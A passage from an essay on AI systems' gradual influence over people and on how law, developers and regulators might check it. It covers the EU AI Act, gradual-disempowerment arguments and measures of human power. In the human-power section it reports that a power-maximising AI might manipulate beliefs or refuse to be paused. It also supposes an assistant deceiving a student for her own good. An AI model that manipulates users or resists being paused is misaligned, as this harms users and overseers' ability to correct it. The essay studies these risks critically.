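The 13% for flattery also looks low next to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found in their test with Reddit quarrels. The two studies used different models, prompts and definitions of flattery, so they don't contradict each other. But readers of one study would get a very different impression of how common flattery is from readers of the other.

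*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions. Language models simulate the users, check that the test questions are suitable, and score the answers on six kinds of behaviour. Overall support was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, the category that matters most for the woman with the reading assistant, and the overall ranking doesn't show this. More capable models did not consistently do better, so we shouldn't expect progress in capability to fix the problem by itself.

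A reading assistant could pass tests like these and still change its users over two years, because each evening's list could look fine on its own. An investigator could check for gradual change by opening test accounts with fixed reading habits and comparing their lists in week 1 and week 100. This would show whether the company's ranking had drifted, even if no real reader had kept her old lists. It would not show how much real readers had changed, and it would miss any drift in the lists that happens only as a reader's habits change.

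### Measuring what people can do

Performative power measures what a firm can do to people. Other researchers are trying to measure how much power people themselves have, so that an AI system could be designed to protect it. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham propose that AI systems should aim to increase such a measure instead of maximising a reward that somebody else has chosen.

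*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a more recent paper on a closely related framework, builds the measure in stages. For each goal a person might have, the AI system estimates how capable she is of reaching it from her present situation. It combines these estimates into a figure for her power, then combines the figures for everyone, and finally takes the future into account. The system needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, but it does not need to assume that they have any particular one.

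Suppose the woman might want to follow the school budget, keep up with celebrities or learn about gardening, and her chances of managing each if she tried are 0.90, 0.96 and 0.84. If we measure her power as the simple average of these chances, it is 0.90. Now suppose the assistant buries council news so deeply that her chance of following the budget would be 0.60. Her power falls to 0.80, whether or not she still cares about the budget. This measure has an advantage over a satisfaction survey, because the company could not raise her score by making her content with less.

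But if she could still find council news as easily as before, the score would stay at 0.90 even if her interest faded. The measure would detect an assistant that made it harder for her to pursue a goal, but not one that only made her want it less. Nussbaum's list of capabilities has the same limitation.

The evidence for such a system is limited so far. Heitzig and Potham analysed some standard situations and ran a learning experiment in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. They think their approach might be safer than maximising rewards, but they call for tests in larger environments with real people. They also say the system might strategically manipulate what people believe and might sometimes refuse to let people pause it. It would do these things only when they increased total human power, so they are unsure whether to count these side effects as faults.

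An assistant that aims to increase people's power might exaggerate how hard it is to find a job so that a student stays at university and has more choices later. She might end up with more power, but a Kantian would still object that the assistant had used her reasoning as a means of steering her. Even with a measure of human power, we therefore still need a separate test for manipulation.

The result also depends on how accurately the system models people. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model and lead to "wishful thinking". If the reading assistant wrongly predicted that anyone who wanted the council minutes would find them, it could bury the minutes without recording any loss of power.

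## What these distinctions mean for the oversight of AI systems

A regulator with good measurements of everything the reading assistant does would still have to decide what to change, and the rival views imply different answers.

Someone who thinks the problem is manipulation would have the regulator ban ways of ranking news that corrupt or bypass readers' reasoning, but leave alone a powerful company that didn't use them. A republican would want checks on the company whatever its methods. Readers could complain about the ranking to a body able to overrule the company, and could move their saved articles and reading history to a rival in minutes. A structural theorist would doubt that contented readers would use either option, and would rather change who owns the service or what its software maximises. On the legitimacy view, the public should decide who may rank a town's news and for what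 purpose. A sceptic would wait for evidence of large effects, and meanwhile try to preserve the local newspaper and other rival influences.

These remedies can conflict. A publicly owned assistant might satisfy a structural theorist, but a republican would see it as a new master unless readers could contest its rankings. *Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025) tries to meet both concerns. Maas argues that AI developers hold uncontrolled power in fields such as healthcare because they make the important decisions, because nobody can fully explain what the systems do, and because wider social structures make the decisions hard to challenge. Making a system easier to explain, or inviting the people it affects to take part voluntarily in its design, is therefore not enough, so Maas also looks to legal change and other forms of ownership.

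Europe's best-known rule on AI influence starts from techniques instead.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans an AI system only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
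- The techniques aim at, or result in, a material distortion of people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission explains how it reads these conditions in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), notes that the guidelines are not binding and that authoritative interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of the fines as one reason to read the ban narrowly.

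If the woman with the reading assistant lives in the EU, the company clearly meets the condition about putting a system on the market, but it is less clear whether the system uses a banned technique. The European Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that work while a person is unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on her decisions, values and opinions. Most of its examples are images too brief to see or sounds too quiet to hear, but it also lists misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. The woman can see every headline on her list but doesn't know how their order affects her interests. An authority could argue on that basis that the technique is subliminal, though a narrow reading would favour the company.

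A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if no human intended it. Citing a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says that a system can learn manipulation from its training data. It makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken suitable precautions. The training objective therefore matters a good deal. If engineers train an assistant to maximise how much someone reads over a year, changing that person's taste helps it do so, and the change is hardly incidental. The same change might be incidental if they trained the assistant only to get the next click.

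The test of material distortion is harder to apply to gradual influence. The Commission requires a substantial impact, which means more than a minor influence. In the invented figures used earlier, the woman's chance of picking a political story falls by at most 0.009 in any week but by 0.58 over two years, so whether the impact is substantial depends on the period an authority looks at. The law also refers to a decision, and she drifted away from the council without deciding to.

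An authority could reply that she was never properly informed. On the Commission's account, an informed decision requires knowing how the system might affect one's own behaviour, and nobody told her that. The authority also wouldn't have to wait until the distortion was complete, because it needs only a sufficient indication that distortion is likely.

The test would do worse in the school-tax referendum, where the ranking raised each reader's chance of voting no from 50% to 50.1%. When a system affects a group, the Commission generally asks whether the system is likely to impair an average member's decision-making, an approach taken from consumer law. The average reader hardly changed, so the test would probably miss a ranking that decided the vote.

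The last condition is significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines divide harm into physical, psychological, and financial or economic. They judge its significance partly by its cumulative effects, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. These factors suit gradual influence well, but they apply only once there is harm to assess. Losing interest in local politics doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories. A town might lose money because nobody noticed a bad budget, but an authority would have to trace the loss to the ranking. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a similar example from data protection law, in which automated profiling for political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

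The company could also protect itself by being open about how its system works. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) quotes the Commission's description of lawful persuasion, which may appeal to reason and emotions as long as it explains the system's objectives and functioning. A notice saying "we rank stories by how long they keep you reading" would help the company's case. Treating disclosure as a defence fits the hidden-influence account of manipulation but not Klenk's.

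So the ban probably doesn't cover the reading assistant. It can cover gradual influence, but mostly when that influence leads to an injury the law already recognises. For example, if the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained had encouraged drug use in real people rather than simulated ones, an authority could point to serious harm and to a technique the system had learned by itself.

### Rules on platforms, models and companions

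Article 25 of Europe's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, without requiring proof of significant harm. The ban doesn't apply where consumer or data protection law already covers the practice, and data protection law might well cover a ranking built on personal data.

The same Act comes closer to the legitimacy view in its rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules apply even if nobody identifies a user whose decision changed. The companies must assess each year whether their services, including their recommendation systems, endanger such things as elections, civic discourse or users' mental well-being. They must then reduce the risks they find, submit to an outside audit, and offer at least one ranking that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

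A company with a few thousand readers in one town is far too small for these duties to apply. The reading assistant may not count as an online platform either, because the Act reserves that term for services that store and publicly spread information supplied by their users, and the assistant ranks articles by journalists. Even a large platform carries out its own risk assessment before anyone else sees the results.

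The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers the models behind such services. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. This covers the referendum better than Article 5 does. But "strategic" fits a propaganda campaign more easily than unplanned drift, and the duty falls on the model's developer, who may know little about how another company ranks its news.

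China has focused on emotional attachment. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some custom agents as the rules approached. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to watch for signs of dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. Looking at a pattern of use suits gradual influence better than looking at a single decision. But a reader who spends half an hour each evening on celebrity news would never see the reminder, and the rules wouldn't cover a service that only ranks articles, because it isn't human-like.

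Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, goes further and defends a right not to be manipulated, both in his 2025 book *Manipulation* and in an earlier paper, *Manipulation as Theft*. In the paper he argues that people have this moral right against officials as well as companies. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a general ban on manipulation would be vague and could cover a great deal of ordinary behaviour. He therefore argues that the law should begin with particular practices, especially those that amount to taking something from people without their informed consent.

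For Sunstein, a hidden subscription fee is an easy case, but the woman's time is harder to judge. If the assistant has lengthened her reading from 20 minutes an evening to 30, that adds about 61 hours a year. This is a large loss if she was tricked into it, but she would say she spent those hours on something she enjoyed.

### What developers promise

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each written their own rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. It includes influence that builds up over several interactions. But a system would have to be far more powerful than the reading assistant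 to reach the threshold, and someone would have to be misusing that system.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk by other means, including limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. These limits target customers who set out to persuade voters, but would miss an assistant that influences customers who only want something to read.

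Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. It says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. One warning sign of manipulation is that Claude would not be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. This standard applies to Claude's own conduct, and whether Claude should help a user write manipulative advertising is a separate question about harm.

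Slow drift could remove this warning sign, because after two years the woman would no longer be upset. To catch the drift, a developer would have to ask how she would have reacted at the start.

Republican political theorists would discount all three sets of rules, even the good ones, because each company can change its own rules at will. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind could also remove the threshold it added, and Anthropic can rewrite its constitution.

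The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a larger example. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. As the Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that month, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

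An outside auditor sounds like the sort of check republicans want, but if the company can dismiss the auditor and keep the report private, the audit is mostly another form of self-restraint. Users have no part in the arrangement and could do nothing if a signatory dropped out. An overseer picked by the president adds a second powerful party but gives users no control over either the overseer or the company.

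The accord can still be useful. If auditors published their findings, breaking its word might seriously harm a company, and Pettit accepts that the fear of ostracism can restrain a powerful neighbour. Voluntary rules can also serve as a first draft of law, written by people who know the systems. A republican could welcome them as a first draft and still say that users remain dominated until somebody outside the company can enforce the rules.

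### When the overseers use AI too

All these checks rely on inspectors, judges and voters who can form their own view of a system. Suppose a media regulator receives 100 complaints a month, has time to investigate ten, and asks an AI assistant to pick the most serious. The assistant tends to rank complaints about slow changes near the bottom because the evidence for them is thin. The officials then choose freely among the ten they see. After a few years they have investigated hardly any cases of gradual influence, and new staff conclude that it is rare.

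Nobody in this invented example has lost any legal authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction on a much larger scale, noting that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It would count them as permanently disempowered only if they also had no realistic way to regain that influence.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known argument that something like this could happen to humanity as a whole. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, later worked on *Who's in Charge?*, the study of real conversations with Claude. Their argument has six steps:

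1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
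4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If this goes far enough in all of them together, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may struggle even to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests mostly on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive, while one funded by oil has less reason to do so and often listens to them less. Rulers also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could supply both the revenue and the security forces. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because a firm that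 insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't.

Their account of culture is closest to the structural view. Ideas and habits have always needed people to carry them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce and pass on much of a culture, that limit weakens. Societies also take time to learn to resist a new kind of influence, as they did with spam, and AI may produce new kinds faster than people can learn.

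Politicians might turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would still vote and ministers would still sign, but officials who wanted to review the advice might need another AI to do it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this reliance could reinforce itself. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive compared with a machine's, so institutions delegate more. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the results, which makes delegating look even more sensible.

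Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the loss of human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes or how complex legislation has become. They also discuss requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that argue for individual people. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since people gain more by evading costlier rules, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

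### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its writer calls very rough, offers the most detailed criticism. It argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. On this view, if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who will be human. People with money will still decide which films and ideas succeed. Presidents and chief executives will have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they are losing control, and there are few enough of these leaders to agree on a response. The writer guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

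A defender can question each part of this. Owning capital helps only while the state protects property. Demand for culture is a weak check if culture also shapes what people demand, as Lukes would point out. And someone can be nominally in charge without making the decisions. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the King's name, though he has almost no say over it. This example is less helpful than it looks, because English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than quiet drift. Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him beheaded, which gave his successors reason to fear defying it.

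Even good AI advisers may not be enough. In an exchange under *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a loyal and brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a truce or find cleverer ways to commit their side to fighting. He isn't sure which, and thinks much depends on whether cooperation problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. This seems the right question to disagree about, because if those problems get easier, aligned AI removes much of the danger.

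It may not matter much to most people whether a dozen billionaires keep control of their AI systems or lose it. A republican theorist would say that a citizen with no check on those billionaires is dominated in either case.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving much of the work until later, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. This is reasonable for changes that people can easily see, such as falling wages. It is much less reassuring when the change affects what people are willing to object to, because fewer of them will want a response by the time one is needed. The notes describe a case in which people choose AI systems that play down the risks, because they don't want to hear that they are giving up too much. They also adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing and take warnings as an attack on their status.

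In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that such stories leave out how people fight back. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the danger worse, and that the society they describe slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that people who feel threatened by a technology usually organise, and that some resist pressure simply because it is pressure. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

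This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies could use their growing wealth to shape public opinion and policy. Jedlička's mechanisms seem most likely to work where a change has visible victims, such as workers who lose their jobs and can find one another and protest. They seem less likely to work where readers have lost an interest, because those readers have no grievance to organize around.

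Others doubt that a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit 2025), Matthew Barnett points out that aristocrats lost influence through the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But most people who judge that change today descend from those who gained by it. The comparison also works only if whoever takes over has at least as good a claim to power as the commoners had, and that would need a separate argument for AI.

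An oversight body can protect its own judgement without settling these questions. The media regulator could give a random tenth of its complaints to staff who work without AI, and compare the cases they choose to investigate with the assistant's choices. That would keep human skills in use and might reveal a bias in the assistant's shortlist. Checking one company's assistant against another's would be cheaper but less reliable, since different models can share the same bias. Neither method would detect a change in outlook that the whole staff already shared.

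### Policing influence is also power over minds

Suppose the regulator does its job well and orders the company to put council news back at the top. It has then used the force of law to change what people read. The woman might reasonably ask why officials know better than she does how to spend her evening. The officials also have a stake in what people read, because some of them would prefer that nobody read about the council at all.

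Kulveit and colleagues see this danger in their own remedies. If a state protects people from harmful AI culture by deciding what is acceptable, it gains great power over how citizens understand the world and becomes harder for them to hold to account. China's draft rules show how closely protection and control can be connected. They would require companies to look out for emotional dependence and also to train on data that reflects "core socialist values".

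The objection has legal force in the United States, where the Constitution protects speech from the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own standards to select and arrange other people's posts. The Court left open whether the same holds for a feed that responds only to what users do. The reading assistant resembles such a feed. It would be odd to call its ranking the company's opinion if nobody there thinks celebrities matter more than schools.

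Leaving the company alone wouldn't free the woman from influence, because someone would still choose the order of her list. But as in the cafeteria, this doesn't show who should choose. A government is also harder to escape than a company, and it can use police to enforce its decisions.

Regulators can often restrain influence without choosing its direction. They can require a company to disclose what its ranking is designed to optimize, let readers choose another order, make leaving easy, and periodically show people how their reading has changed. These requirements give readers more control without giving officials a say over which stories they see. Sunstein's view that the right against manipulation also holds against officials supports this approach, as does Pettit's demand that citizens be able to contest what the state does. A regulator's orders should be public, and both readers and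 companies should be able to challenge them in court.

Such rules still involve some influence. Somebody has to choose the default order, and most readers never change it. A reminder such as "you used to read about the council" pushes readers a little in one direction, however neutral its wording. Officials can at least make these choices openly and let people reverse them.

Article 5 is worded narrowly partly because of the same worry. A ban limited to cases of significant harm gives officials little room to punish ideas they dislike, but it also leaves out most gradual influence. If lawmakers dropped the harm requirement and banned any large change in what people want, the ban would cover the reading assistant, but it would also cover many teachers, churches and anti-smoking campaigns, and officials would have to choose which of them to prosecute.

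The second woman in the earlier example would be a useful test of any such law, because her assistant used the same method to move her from celebrity news to news about the council. A regulator who fined the first company and praised the second would be enforcing a view about what people ought to read.
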